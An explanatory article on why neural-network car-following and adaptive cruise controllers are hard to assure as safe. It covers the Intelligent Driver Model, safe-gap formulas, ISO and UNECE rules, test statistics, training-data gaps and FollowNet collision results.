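# Why neural network car-following controllers are hard to assure as safe, and whether added layers make them worse

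## What does a learned car-following controller do?

Car-following means controlling a vehicle's speed in response to the vehicle directly ahead in the lane. Traffic engineers have studied it since General Motors ran experiments on it in the 1950s. Many new cars now automate it with adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and slows to keep a distance from the car in front while the human driver supervises. Any such system uses a controller, the software that decides many times a second how hard to accelerate or brake.

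An engineer can write that rule by hand. In a learned controller, the rule is a neural network, which is a formula with hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers using recorded driving or trials in simulation. A car controlled by such a network can match recorded driving closely and still hit the car ahead in a situation nobody thought to test.

Three numbers describe the situation at any moment: the following car's speed v, the gap s in metres between its front bumper and the rear of the lead car, and the closing speed Δv, which is the following car's speed minus the lead car's. Δv is positive when the gap is shrinking, though some papers use the opposite sign. From these, the controller outputs the acceleration a, which is negative for braking. *RACER* (Li, Halatsis and Stern, 2023) defines a car-following model as this mapping, a = f(s, Δv, v).

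The motion then follows from school physics. Over a short time step Δt,

new speed = v + a·Δt

new gap = s − Δv·Δt

For example, a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 40 m behind a lead car travelling at 28 m/s. Its time headway, the gap divided by its own speed, is 1.33 seconds. If the controller commands an acceleration of a = −1 m/s², a tenth of a second later the car's speed is 29.9 m/s and the gap is 39.8 m. The controller then computes a new acceleration from the updated values. It receives the lead car's speed as an input at every step but does not control it.

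### The Intelligent Driver Model

The standard hand-written rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. In the simple form that they worked with it reads

a = A·[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (D/s)²]

D = s₀ + T·v + v·Δv / (2·√(A·B))

The first two terms in the square bracket give the car's acceleration on an open road. A is the maximum acceleration (0.73 m/s² in their simulations) and v₀ is the driver's desired speed (120 km/h). With nothing ahead, a stationary car accelerates at A, and the acceleration falls to zero as v approaches v₀. The last term adds braking based on the squared ratio of the desired gap D to the actual gap s, so braking grows quickly once the car is too close.

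The desired gap, D, has three parts. The first, s₀, is the distance kept in a standing queue, 2 m. The second, T·v, is the distance the car travels in a fixed time headway of 1.6 seconds. The third depends on the closing speed and on B, the deceleration a driver finds comfortable (1.67 m/s²). At 30 m/s behind a lead car at the same speed, D is 50 m. If the lead car is 5 m/s slower, D is about 118 m, so the car starts to brake well before it gets close.

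That dependence on closing speed keeps the IDM from crashing. Treiber and colleagues compared it with an older rule, the optimal-velocity model, that uses only the gap and the car's own speed. With typical settings, the older rule avoids crashes only if the car adapts its speed within 0.9 seconds, which requires unrealistic accelerations. The IDM instead adjusts its braking to how urgently the car needs to stop. Let k be the minimum constant deceleration needed to stop in time, and B the comfortable deceleration. For a stationary obstacle, the formula gives a deceleration of roughly k²/B. When k is above B, the car brakes harder than strictly necessary, which reduces the deceleration it still needs. When k is below B, it brakes more gently than k. In both cases the deceleration settles towards B.

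Treiber and colleagues call the model collision-free on these grounds, but the equation has no upper limit on braking. If a car travelling at 30 m/s is 30 m from a stationary obstacle, k is 15 m/s² and the formula gives a deceleration of about 135 m/s², which is nearly fourteen times the acceleration of gravity and more than any brakes can deliver.

### The network

A feed-forward neural network computes the same kind of function, three numbers in and one out, but does so in stages called layers. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The common choice, and the one that Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, used for their cruise-control networks, is the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

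ReLU(r) = max(0, r)

Each neuron in the first hidden layer leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Neurons in the next hidden layer do the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on, until an output layer combines the last set of values into an acceleration.

One neuron is easy to follow. For example, a neuron with weights of 1.5 on speed v, −1 on the gap s and 0 on the closing speed computes max(0, 1.5·v − s), which is positive when the time headway is below 1.5 seconds and zero otherwise. If the output layer multiplies this value by −0.1, the neuron contributes 0.5 m/s² of braking for a car at 30 m/s with a gap of 40 m, and none if the gap is 50 m. A ReLU network combines many such neurons, and between the points where neurons turn on or off, the acceleration is a linear function of the three inputs. However, the weights are set by training and need not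 correspond to conditions a person would recognise, such as "closer than 1.5 seconds".

Depth is the number of hidden layers, and width is the number of neurons in each. Wu and Work (2018), in *Connections between classical car following models and artificial neural networks*, built two networks that are useful to compare, one with a single hidden layer of 96 neurons and the other with three hidden layers of 32. Both have 96 hidden neurons and the same three inputs, but the wide network has 481 adjustable parameters (weights and constants) and the deep one has 2,273, because every neuron in a later hidden layer is connected to all 32 neurons in the layer before it. The IDM, in the form above, has six parameters. Anyone comparing a deeper controller with a shallower one therefore has to check what else changed along with the depth.

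Wu and Work also showed that another classical hand-written rule, the full velocity difference model, is mathematically identical to a small neural network with a suitable activation function. A learned network differs from such a rule mainly in how many parameters it has and in whether a person or a training algorithm chose them.

### Two ways of training

In imitation learning the designer collects examples, each consisting of a state and the acceleration that some driver or machine chose in that state. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the average squared error small:

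error = (1/N) · Σ (recorded acceleration − network's acceleration)²

The examples can come from software instead of people. Wu and Work used a simulation of ten cars circling a 250-metre track under a known rule, and Demarchi and colleagues fed random inputs to an existing ACC function and recorded its outputs.

In reinforcement learning, the network learns by driving a simulated car, without needing recorded answers. At each step it receives the state, outputs an acceleration and gets back a numerical reward, which has to capture the designer's idea of good driving. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) describes training as a search for the mapping from states to actions that maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

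A common algorithm for this is deep deterministic policy gradient, which suits continuous actions such as acceleration. It trains two networks, an actor that outputs the acceleration and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from it. Random noise added to the actor's output makes the simulated car try other accelerations. The algorithm also stores past steps in a buffer and learns from random samples of them rather than only the latest one.

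*Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that hand-written and supervised models both aim to emulate human drivers. Reinforcement learning can instead reward driving that no one has recorded, though it can also reward imitation. In *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the lead car replays its recorded motion while the network drives the follower, and the reward depends on how closely the simulated gap matches the one the human driver kept.

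### What counts as safe

Both training objectives are averages over recorded examples or simulated trips, but safety has to hold in every case. From here on, "safe" means that the following car never hits the lead car, whatever the lead car does within stated physical limits.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned this into a formula for the smallest safe gap. They wrote at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and called their framework Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The worst case they consider is simple: the lead car brakes as hard as the limits allow, the following car takes some time to respond, and then it brakes too until both have stopped. The gap must cover the difference between the two stopping distances. If the follower merely holds its speed while it responds,

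smallest safe gap = (own speed × response time) + own speed² / (2 × own braking) − lead speed² / (2 × lead braking)

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the follower responds after one second and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the lead car brakes at 6 m/s². The follower covers 30 m before its brakes come on and another 900/8 = 112.5 m while braking. The lead car covers 900/12 = 75 m. To avoid a collision, the initial gap has to be at least 30 + 112.5 − 75 = 67.5 m, a time headway of 2.25 seconds. The lead car stops after 5 seconds, and the follower keeps moving for another 3.5 seconds.

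Why assume that the lead car has the better brakes? *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a later introduction to the framework, explains the two rates as emergency braking for the car in front and comfortable braking for the car behind. The full formula also allows for a follower that is still accelerating during its response time, since nothing constrains what it does before it responds. The answer moves a good deal with these assumptions:

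| Change to the example | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5 m |
| Follower also brakes at 6 m/s² | 30 m |
| Follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during the response second | 84 m |
| Lead car brakes at 8 m/s² | 86.25 m |
| Lead car stops dead | 142.5 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in choosing the assumed limit on the lead car's braking. If the lead car brakes harder than the limit, their proof no longer holds and there may be a crash. But if the limit is very high, the follower has to treat every moving car as stationary, and traffic cannot flow. They want regulators to set the values.

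Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also require the follower to react when the gap becomes too small. After the response time, it must brake at no less than the assumed rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. They prove by induction that a follower that always does this never hits the car ahead, provided the lead car stays within its braking limit and does not reverse.

The IDM's reputation as "collision-free" was true of a simulated driver with instant reactions and unlimited brakes. An IDM driver with a desired speed of 180 km/h, and the other settings as above, settles about 54 m behind a lead car at 30 m/s. With a one-second delay and brakes limited to 4 m/s², the same arithmetic puts the driver about 14 m too close to avoid a collision if the lead car makes an emergency stop. A learned controller needs the same scrutiny, and its formula is much harder to read.

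### What production cars use

Demarchi and colleagues state that production vehicles implement ACC with "classical control laws". *Significance of low-level control to string stability under adaptive cruise control* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail. Radar manufacturers such as Bosch and Continental often supply the whole unit to carmakers. The radar updates about 20 times a second. A planner turns the measured gap and lead speed into a target speed or acceleration, and a lower-level controller running at about 100 times a second converts the target into throttle and brake commands.

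Factory code is proprietary, so Zhou and colleagues studied Comma.ai's Openpilot, an open-source system that can override the built-in ACC on many ordinary cars. Its earlier planner and a later version both work without a neural network. The earlier one was a linear rule that set the target speed to the lead car's speed plus a correction proportional to the error in the gap. The later one used model predictive control, which repeatedly predicts the next ten seconds and picks the acceleration with the lowest total penalty for closeness to collision, error in the gap, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

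A learned controller would replace the planner in this chain. The lower level would remain, and so would the lag between the commanded acceleration and the acceleration the car achieves. The two-line update given earlier leaves out this lag. Zhou and colleagues found that the lower level significantly affects whether a following car damps or amplifies the speed changes of the car ahead.

It is less certain how far this describes cars on sale in 2026, because Zhou and colleagues were writing in 2022 and inferred factory practice partly from a single open system. A car can also use learned perception without a learned controller. Some camera-based systems use neural networks to find the lead car in the image and estimate its distance, but a hand-written rule can still decide the acceleration.

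### Predicting and driving

The same function from gap, closing speed and own speed to acceleration can either predict what a driver or an existing ACC system will do, for use in a traffic simulation, or drive a car. *Car-Following Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reviews both kinds of work together and notes that car-following algorithms are used in both traffic simulations and many production vehicles. The IDM began as a model of traffic.

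The two purposes call for different tests. A predictor is judged by its accuracy, so if the drivers in the data follow too closely, a good predictor will reproduce that behavior. The same network would be dangerous if it controlled a car, even though its prediction error is low. Conversely, a controller that always kept the 67.5 m gap from the worked example would predict most human drivers badly.

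Researchers do not always say whether their model is meant to predict driving or to control a car. Li and colleagues designed their network to predict how ACC cars behave, and they compare it with its rivals on errors in acceleration, speed and gap. Yet they describe the constraints they build into it as critical for models that control autonomous vehicles. They also write, in their survey of earlier work, that adding layers to a network used for control may lead to less safe behaviour. Low prediction error can neither confirm nor refute that claim, because it concerns how a car drives under the network's control.

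## What must be shown before a cruise controller is accepted as safe?

A low prediction error is no evidence that a controller drives safely, so a manufacturer has to offer other evidence, usually in a safety case. This is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions, with evidence for each step. For a car-following controller, the top claim might be that, on dry motorways at up to 30 m/s, the car hits the vehicle ahead no more often than a competent driver would. Nobody can check that directly before the car goes on sale, so engineers break it into claims they can check, such as that the radar measures the gap accurately or that a failed sensor switches the system off. The two most important of these claims are that the written requirements are strict enough to prevent collisions and that the software meets them.

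UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, legally defines "safe enough" by comparison with manual driving. (UNECE is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, through which most car-making countries agree on vehicle rules.) A risk is unreasonable if the overall level of risk is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. This standard is laxer than requiring the controller never to hit a lead car that stays within its braking limit. Applying it requires measuring or estimating the rates of risk both with the system and with manual driving.

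### The standards and the rules

The oldest relevant document, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Adaptive cruise control systems* (2018), better known as ISO 15622, sets minimum functions and test procedures for ACC. It uses the term "time gap" for time headway. Its tests check whether the system can find a target at a distance, tell two targets apart, follow one round a curve and stop behind one. None of these tests depends on how the controller works internally.

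The standard also does not require an ACC system to react to stationary or slow-moving objects. An object counts as slow if its speed is below 1 m/s or a tenth of the car's own speed, whichever is higher. At 30 m/s, that exempts anything slower than 3 m/s. A car could therefore meet the standard and still drive into a queue that was already stationary when the radar first detected it.

Two general standards cover different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by a malfunction, such as a corrupted memory cell that changes a stored gap of 20 m to 200 m. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. A learned controller that brakes too late because its training data held few emergency stops belongs under ISO 21448, since the hardware works and the program correctly computes the network's output from its weights.

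ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance for vehicle systems that use AI. It covers inadequate outputs as well as systematic and hardware errors. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. By February 2026, ISO had marked this one for revision.

All four are voluntary unless a contract, a regulator or a court holds a company to them. Regulation 171 is different because it governs type approval, the check an authority makes on a vehicle model before the maker may sell it. It applies to systems that give sustained assistance with steering and speed together while the driver supervises, so it does not cover a car with ACC alone.

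Even for the systems it covers, Regulation 171 sets no minimum headway. The system has to "support the driver" in keeping to national rules on following distance. For cars and vans, the maker can satisfy this by having the car either display the headway setting permanently or tell the driver on first activation that the setting is below 2 seconds. The wording on that notice may change, as GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a May 2026 proposal to amend the paragraph.

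Governments adopted new rules for self-driving cars in late June 2026, but the rules do not cover assisted driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, governments passed the same text under two treaties. The 1958 agreement has 62 parties, and a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to it and voted for the text under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

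Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News (2026) said in about a month, while the secretary of the responsible working party told AFP that he expected January 2027. The later date fits the usual procedure for the 1958 agreement. For Regulation 171, governments had six months from 22 March 2024 to respond to the draft, and it entered into force on 22 September (United Nations, 2024). China is also preparing a mandatory national standard, which was going through approval in June (王, 2026, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*).

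| Document | Subject | Status in October 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 15622 | ACC performance | 2018 edition current, successor in draft | Nobody by itself |
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults | 2018 edition | Nobody by itself |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault | 2022 edition | Nobody by itself |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published December 2024, marked for revision | Nobody by itself |
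| UN Regulation 171 | Assistance with speed and steering | In force since September 2024 | Makers seeking approval in countries that apply it |
| UN Regulation 185 (1958 agreement) | Automated driving | Adopted, expected in force January 2027 | The same, once in force |
| UN Global Technical Regulation (1998 agreement) | Automated driving | Adopted | Makers, once a country puts it into national law |

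### One requirement, from hazard to test

The requirement to keep a minimum time headway, for example, addresses the hazard of following too closely to stop in time if the lead car brakes hard. Under ISO 26262, engineers grade a hazard by how severe the injuries are likely to be, how often the situation arises and how likely the driver is to prevent harm. The grade determines how rigorous the later steps must be.

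To write a specification they need a number. With the earlier worst-case assumptions (one second to respond, then braking at 4 m/s² against the lead car's 6 m/s²) and both cars at the same speed v,

smallest safe gap = v + v²/8 − v²/12 = v + v²/24

Dividing by v gives a headway of 1 + v/24 seconds, which is 1.83 seconds at 20 m/s and, as before, 2.25 seconds at 30 m/s. The specification can therefore read: "At speeds up to 30 m/s, the controller shall not accelerate while the time headway is below 2.25 seconds." It also needs a requirement for closing in on a slower car, because at 30 m/s behind a car travelling at 25 m/s, the smallest safe gap is about 90 m, or 3 seconds.

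In a hand-written controller, the specification becomes one line, which runs after the main rule has computed an acceleration a:

if s < 2.25·v, then a = min(a, 0)

A reviewer can compare this line with the sentence it implements. At 30 m/s the behaviour changes at a gap of 67.5 m, so a tester can check both sides of the boundary with one run at 67 m and another at 68 m. The run at 67 m is also evidence of how the controller behaves at 50 m, because the same line handles both gaps. If someone later raises the limit to 2.5 seconds, the team knows which line to edit and which tests to repeat.

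The hazard and the specification stay the same for a learned controller, since they concern the car and the road. The difficulty begins with the code. Wu and Work's deeper network has 2,273 parameters, and none of them is the 2.25. The program that runs the network is a short loop of arithmetic that is identical for a good network and a dangerous one, so reviewing it reveals almost nothing about headway.

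Engineers also measure coverage, the share of a program's lines and branches that the tests have run. In ordinary software, low coverage means that some behaviour hasn't been tested. A handful of inputs can run every line of the code that computes a neural network's output, so coverage looks complete after a few seconds of driving, even though most of the network's behaviour is still untested.

Testing also has to cover more cases, because the controller's acceleration response can change slope wherever a neuron switches on or off, and those points need not coincide with the headway limit. Passing a test at 67 m therefore no longer shows that the controller would pass at 50 m.

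Type approval under Regulation 171 also relies on a strategy that can be described. The manufacturer has to list every input variable with its working range and describe how each one affects the system's behaviour. The authority then judges whether the explanation of the strategy is "understandable, logical", and test results have to match the description. A developer can partly describe a network with only three inputs by plotting its acceleration against gap and closing speed at several fixed speeds, but the plots give no reason to expect the same pattern between the plotted points.

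The wording of Regulation 171 makes this gap more serious. Where a UNECE requirement uses the words "shall be designed to", the annex on assessment says that testing is not a comprehensive way to verify it and calls for an assessment of the design, "e.g. its control strategies". One such requirement is that the control strategy reduce the risk of collisions. The regulation therefore relies on inspecting the control strategy, which is the hardest part of a learned controller's design to read.

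### What the newer documents accept instead

ISO says ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties of AI systems that can support "a convincing safety assurance claim". That support comes from the topics covered in ISO's draft, whose contents list includes chapters or sections on measurements and thresholds, deriving safety requirements, architecture and development, and data.

For the headway requirement, a developer might show that the training data contain plenty of short gaps and hard braking, and that the simulated car stays more than 2.25 seconds behind the car ahead in some very high share of steady following. The developer could also add a separate component that overrides the network when the gap is too short, or prove mathematically that the network's output obeys the limit over a range of inputs. Each of these supports the claim that the software meets its requirement, without the developer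 having to point to a line of code. The document covers machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, so the developer has to argue that the chosen measurements and thresholds are adequate.

According to a report on the March 2026 session, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the new draft rules for automated driving also rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that they must audit their safety processes over the system's whole life. The system has to match or exceed a competent human driver.

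A safety case has an advantage over a fixed list of track tests, which encourages manufacturers to tune the car to those tests. A learned controller is especially easy to tune this way. But a safety case is only as good as the assessor's ability to find the weak step in it. An assessor who cannot trace the network's behaviour to a rule relies heavily on test results, and even a long record of runs without failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

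### What a clean test record can establish

In one of Regulation 171's track tests, a car travelling at 70 km/h cuts in ahead of the test car, which is travelling at 120 km/h, and finishes the manoeuvre 1.5 seconds before the two would collide. The closing speed is 13.9 m/s and the gap is 20.8 m, so the test car must immediately brake at 13.9²/(2 × 20.8), or about 4.6 m/s², to avoid a collision. If it takes 0.3 seconds to respond, it must brake at 5.8 m/s². This test is demanding and would probably expose a controller that could not handle such a cut-in.

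The authority has to run each such base test at least twice. If one run fails, it repeats the test once, and two successes count as a pass. Elsewhere, the regulation accepts that a system has a declared capability if it behaves as required in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. These runs are spot checks on the manufacturer's documents, with a driver ready to take over. They are very weak statistical evidence, because a system that fails three runs in four would still pass two out of two about 6% of the time.

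To see what a longer record supports, let p be the probability that the controller fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean runs therefore give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, or three collisions per thousand such situations. Even the claim that a system succeeds 90% of the time requires 29 clean runs. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim as 3,000 clean ones.

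Road safety targets are far lower rates. A target of one fatal crash per 100 million miles (161 million km) would be close to the rate on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that a system does no worse, it would have to drive 300 million miles, or about 480 million km, without a fatal crash. One car driving day and night at 108 km/h would take about 510 years to cover that distance, and a hundred cars would take about five. A target for rear-end crashes alone would be even lower, so the distance would be longer.

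Developers can avoid driving this far by testing the dangerous moments and skipping the uneventful kilometres. Suppose a lead car makes an emergency stop once in 10,000 km, and the target is at most one collision from this cause per 10 million km. The controller may then collide in at most one emergency stop in a thousand. Supporting that claim takes 3,000 simulated stops without a collision, compared with 30 million km of ordinary driving. This method depends on two assumptions that the 3,000 runs do not establish: that emergency stops are that rare, and that the simulated stops resemble real ones in speed, gap, braking force and road surface.

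This second condition limits every such bound, because the failure rate p is an average over the scenarios from which the tester drew the trials. For example, a network might collide only if the headway is under one second and the lead car brakes harder than 7 m/s². If one test scenario in 10,000 has both features, the network has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a collision. In dense traffic where 2% of scenarios have both, the same network fails in 2% of cases, almost seven times the bound, even though the bound was calculated correctly for the scenarios tested. Regulation 171 partly addresses this with extended tests that vary the vehicle type, speeds and timing, but the authority still has to choose the variations.

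The trials must also be independent. A developer with 50 recorded lead-car trajectories can simulate each one 20 times with small changes and report 1,000 runs. If the changes hardly matter, the evidence is closer to 50 trials, and the failure rate could still be about 6%. Retraining also affects the evidence. If a team retrains a failed controller until it passes the same scenarios, those scenarios have become part of the training, and passing them all no longer supports the 3/n bound.

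### After retraining

An engineer who changes the headway limit in a hand-written controller can argue that the code for sensor failures is unchanged, so its old test results still hold. The same argument doesn't work for a neural network, because retraining may change any of its weights. A retrained network that brakes better when a car cuts in may brake worse behind a lorry, so the thousand clean runs recorded before retraining can't be assumed to hold afterwards.

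The developer could try to reuse the old evidence by showing that the new network drives like the old one, but that claim needs the same sort of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the two versions differ materially in fewer than one scenario in a thousand, the developer has to compare them in 3,000 fresh scenarios and find no material difference. Someone also has to decide what counts as material, since the two networks will rarely output identical accelerations. Running 3,000 scenarios per version is easy in simulation, whereas driving hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road per version is not feasible. However, anyone who uses simulation for approval under Regulation 171 has to give the authority an assessment of the simulator's credibility.

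The regulation does not specify how much retesting a change requires. A manufacturer must give the approved software an identifier and update that identifier when new software alters the function of a unit. It must also notify the authority of any modification to the approved type, which includes the system's characteristics and design. The authority can extend the existing approval, ask for further tests first or require a new approval. The regulation does not single out neural networks, and UNECE would presumably defend this by saying that the regulation is meant to be technologically neutral. An authority used to conventional software might reasonably ask how large a change is, but the number of altered weights in a network is a poor guide to the size of the change.

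Monitoring cars in service can provide data over distances too long for any test programme. Manufacturers have to report at least once a year on the distance driven with the system active and on known collisions that injured someone or set off an airbag. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 10,000 km a year with the system on would cover a billion kilometres, twice the distance calculated above. At the target rate, about six fatal crashes would occur over that distance. If the manufacturer sends out a retrained network halfway through the year, each version will have driven only part of the billion kilometres.

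## Why does learning from recorded trajectories leave gaps?

Researchers usually train car-following networks on far less than the billion kilometres of driving that a fleet in service could supply in a year. Qin, Li and colleagues (2023) estimate in *A CNN-LSTM Car-Following Model Considering Generalization Ability* that about 80% of learned models use one source, NGSIM. NGSIM is a set of trajectories that the US Federal Highway Administration extracted from video of a few American roads.

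When a network trained on recorded trajectories drives badly, people often say it has overfitted. They may mean that it has fitted noise in a small sample, that the recordings lack the dangerous events that matter most, or that the road, the drivers ahead or the vehicle itself now differ from those in the recordings. Each problem needs its own test, and collecting more of the same data reliably fixes only the first.

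### Noise, missing events and new places

Researchers have to compute accelerations from the positions recorded on video. At ten readings a second, a 10 cm error in a single position produces a false acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice that of gravity. Smoothing removes much of this error, but a network with thousands of parameters can still fit what remains, along with the quirks of a few drivers, which is overfitting in the strict sense. The developer can detect it by checking whether the network's error is much higher on other events from the same source than on the training events. More recordings from the same road help, because the noise differs between events and the network can no longer fit all of it.

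The comparison works only if the test events are separate from the training data. *Towards Robust Car Following Dynamics Modeling via Blackbox Models* (Shahid and Fleming, 2024) trained on the first 80% of each time series and tested on the remaining 20%, so the test data came from the same driver on the same trip. Its best networks had typical gap errors of only 0.08 to 0.41 m, but this is weak evidence of how they would perform on other drivers' data. *MetaFollower* (2024) used a harder test, training on drivers 1 to 33 and testing on drivers 34 to 44.

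Missing events are a problem even when the network fits the recordings perfectly. HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, yields about 12,500 car-following events of 15 seconds each. At a typical 80 km/h, that is roughly 4,200 km of driving. If a lead car makes an emergency stop once in 10,000 km, as assumed earlier, the expected number of emergency stops in the dataset is 0.4.

Even if an emergency stop did occur in the recordings, it would hardly affect training. If the network's gap were wrong by 20 m throughout that event, the squared error would be 400 m², but averaged over some 8,800 training events it would add less than 0.05 m² to an average of about 24 m². Ten times as many recordings would contain about four emergency stops, but in the same proportion as before, so the stops would still add very little to the average.

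Researchers can remove more of the dangerous events when they select which ones to use. They commonly require the follower to stay behind the same lead car for at least 15 or 30 seconds, which excludes a driver who swerves into the next lane after ten seconds to avoid a crash.

Testing on a random sample of the recordings cannot reveal this gap, because the sample lacks the same events that the training set lacks, so the developer has to create them. One method, described in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), is to copy a simulated scene at a chosen instant, make the lead car brake in the copy, and record how close the follower comes. The study turned 700 scenarios into 4,200 braking tests.

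Developers can also train on created events. *CriticalScenes* (2026) did this for planners that control both steering and speed, and tested them in 2,000 simulated runs. One planner's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, although its predictions matched recorded paths less closely. That planner was also given 27 template paths to choose from instead of 18, so its results reflect both the created events and the extra paths. A second planner's collision rate barely improved, from 66.7% to 65.2%, so adding the missing events does not guarantee that a network learns to handle them.

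Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the situations a network encounters in use. A network trained on trajectories recorded behind patient drivers may have to follow impatient ones or control a heavier vehicle. Researchers can test for this by training a network on one data source and measuring its performance on another without retraining. If the network is used on a new road, data from that road would help, but more recordings from the original road would not solve the problem because they contain little information about the new one.

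### The FollowNet benchmark

*FollowNet* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides the best public comparison of collisions. It applies the same selection rules to five public datasets to get about 80,900 car-following events. Cameras above the road recorded HighD and NGSIM. From NGSIM, the paper uses the I-80 motorway section, which covers 15 minutes before the evening peak. SPMD, an American trial of vehicles that communicate by radio, supplied two sets, DAS1 and DAS2. Waymo and Lyft recorded theirs from self-driving cars in traffic.

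In every event, the follower stayed behind the same lead car for at least 15 seconds. Chen and colleagues split each dataset at random, with 70% of events for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for the final test. They compared five models, all with the same three inputs: the gap, the follower's speed and the relative speed.

Two are classical formulas, the IDM and the Gazis-Herman-Rothery model (GHR). In GHR, acceleration depends on the speed difference, scaled by the follower's speed and the gap. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects sets of parameters, tuned both formulas to the data.

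The other three are neural networks. The plain network has three feed-forward layers. The LSTM (long short-term memory) network is recurrent, so it carries information forward from earlier moments. Chen and colleagues trained both to minimise the squared error in the gap. They trained the third with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method, rewarding it for staying close to the human's gap and penalising it for collisions.

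In the test, each model drives a simulated follower, and an event counts as a collision if the gap falls below zero. The table gives the mean squared error in the gap, in m², and the number of collisions, with the rate per thousand events in brackets. The GHR, the IDM and the DDPG network had no collisions in any dataset.

| Dataset | Test events | GHR error | IDM error | DDPG error | Plain network error | LSTM error | Plain network collisions | LSTM collisions |
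|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighD | 1,881 | 23.8 | 27.5 | 38.5 | 24.1 | 22.9 | 75 (39.87) | 7 (3.72) |
| DAS1 | 2,499 | 549.7 | 369.0 | 199.4 | 56.0 | 70.7 | 291 (116.44) | 274 (109.64) |
| DAS2 | 3,637 | 119.9 | 138.7 | 89.3 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 87 (23.92) | 56 (15.39) |
| Waymo | 216 | 45.5 | 39.2 | 33.9 | 16.8 | 13.8 | 10 (46.29) | 1 (4.62) |
| NGSIM | 289 | 62.2 | 55.0 | 46.9 | 29.0 | 23.9 | 1 (3.46) | 5 (17.30) |
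| Lyft | 3,614 | 178.0 | 104.3 | 87.0 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 0 | 0 |

These are collisions in ordinary traffic. The human drivers followed the same lead cars through the same events without colliding, but on DAS1 the plain network hit the lead car in more than one in nine events.

### How a more accurate model can crash more often

On HighD, the average errors of the GHR, the plain network and the LSTM are within about 5% of one another, but the GHR had no collisions, the plain network had 75 and the LSTM had 7. The average error is therefore almost useless for judging which of them is safe.

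One reason is that squared error penalizes a gap that is too long as much as one that is too short by the same amount, and adds no extra penalty for a collision. Suppose a human follows 5 m behind the lead car in slow traffic. A model that keeps a 15 m gap is safe but has a squared error of 100 m², while a model that comes 5.5 m closer than the human has hit the lead car but has a squared error of only about 30 m².

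The classical models' large errors on DAS1 probably come from gaps that are too long. The GHR's mean squared error there corresponds to a typical error of 23 m, while the average gap in the data is around 25 m. A model that follows too closely collides once its error reaches the human's own gap, so errors of that size are much easier to reach by falling behind. Long gaps also make errors less likely to cause collisions. On Lyft, both supervised networks had mean squared errors of about 26 m², slightly more than on HighD, but no collisions. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because of the large following gaps in that dataset.

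An average also hides the worst events. *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025) compared an LSTM with a GRU, a simpler recurrent network. The GRU's median loss was about a fifth higher (15.6 against 12.7), but the loss exceeded in 5% of cases was nearly twice as high (179 against 96).

### How much the small counts can support

The Waymo test has only 216 events, so rates of 4.62 or 46.29 collisions per thousand suggest more precision than the data support. One collision in 216 events is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 0.1 to 26 per thousand, and ten collisions with a rate of about 22 to 84.

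Comparing two models can be informative even when their separate collision rates are not. If the plain network and the LSTM were equally likely to crash, eleven collisions would split at least as unevenly as ten to one only about 1% of the time. On NGSIM, where the plain network had one collision and the LSTM had five, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the data do not show which is safer. The LSTM's single Waymo collision does not show that it is worse than the models with none, since zero collisions in 216 events is consistent with a rate of up to 14 per thousand.

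These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of test events. Training the same network again from different random starting weights can produce a different controller. Chen and colleagues give one count for each model and dataset, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

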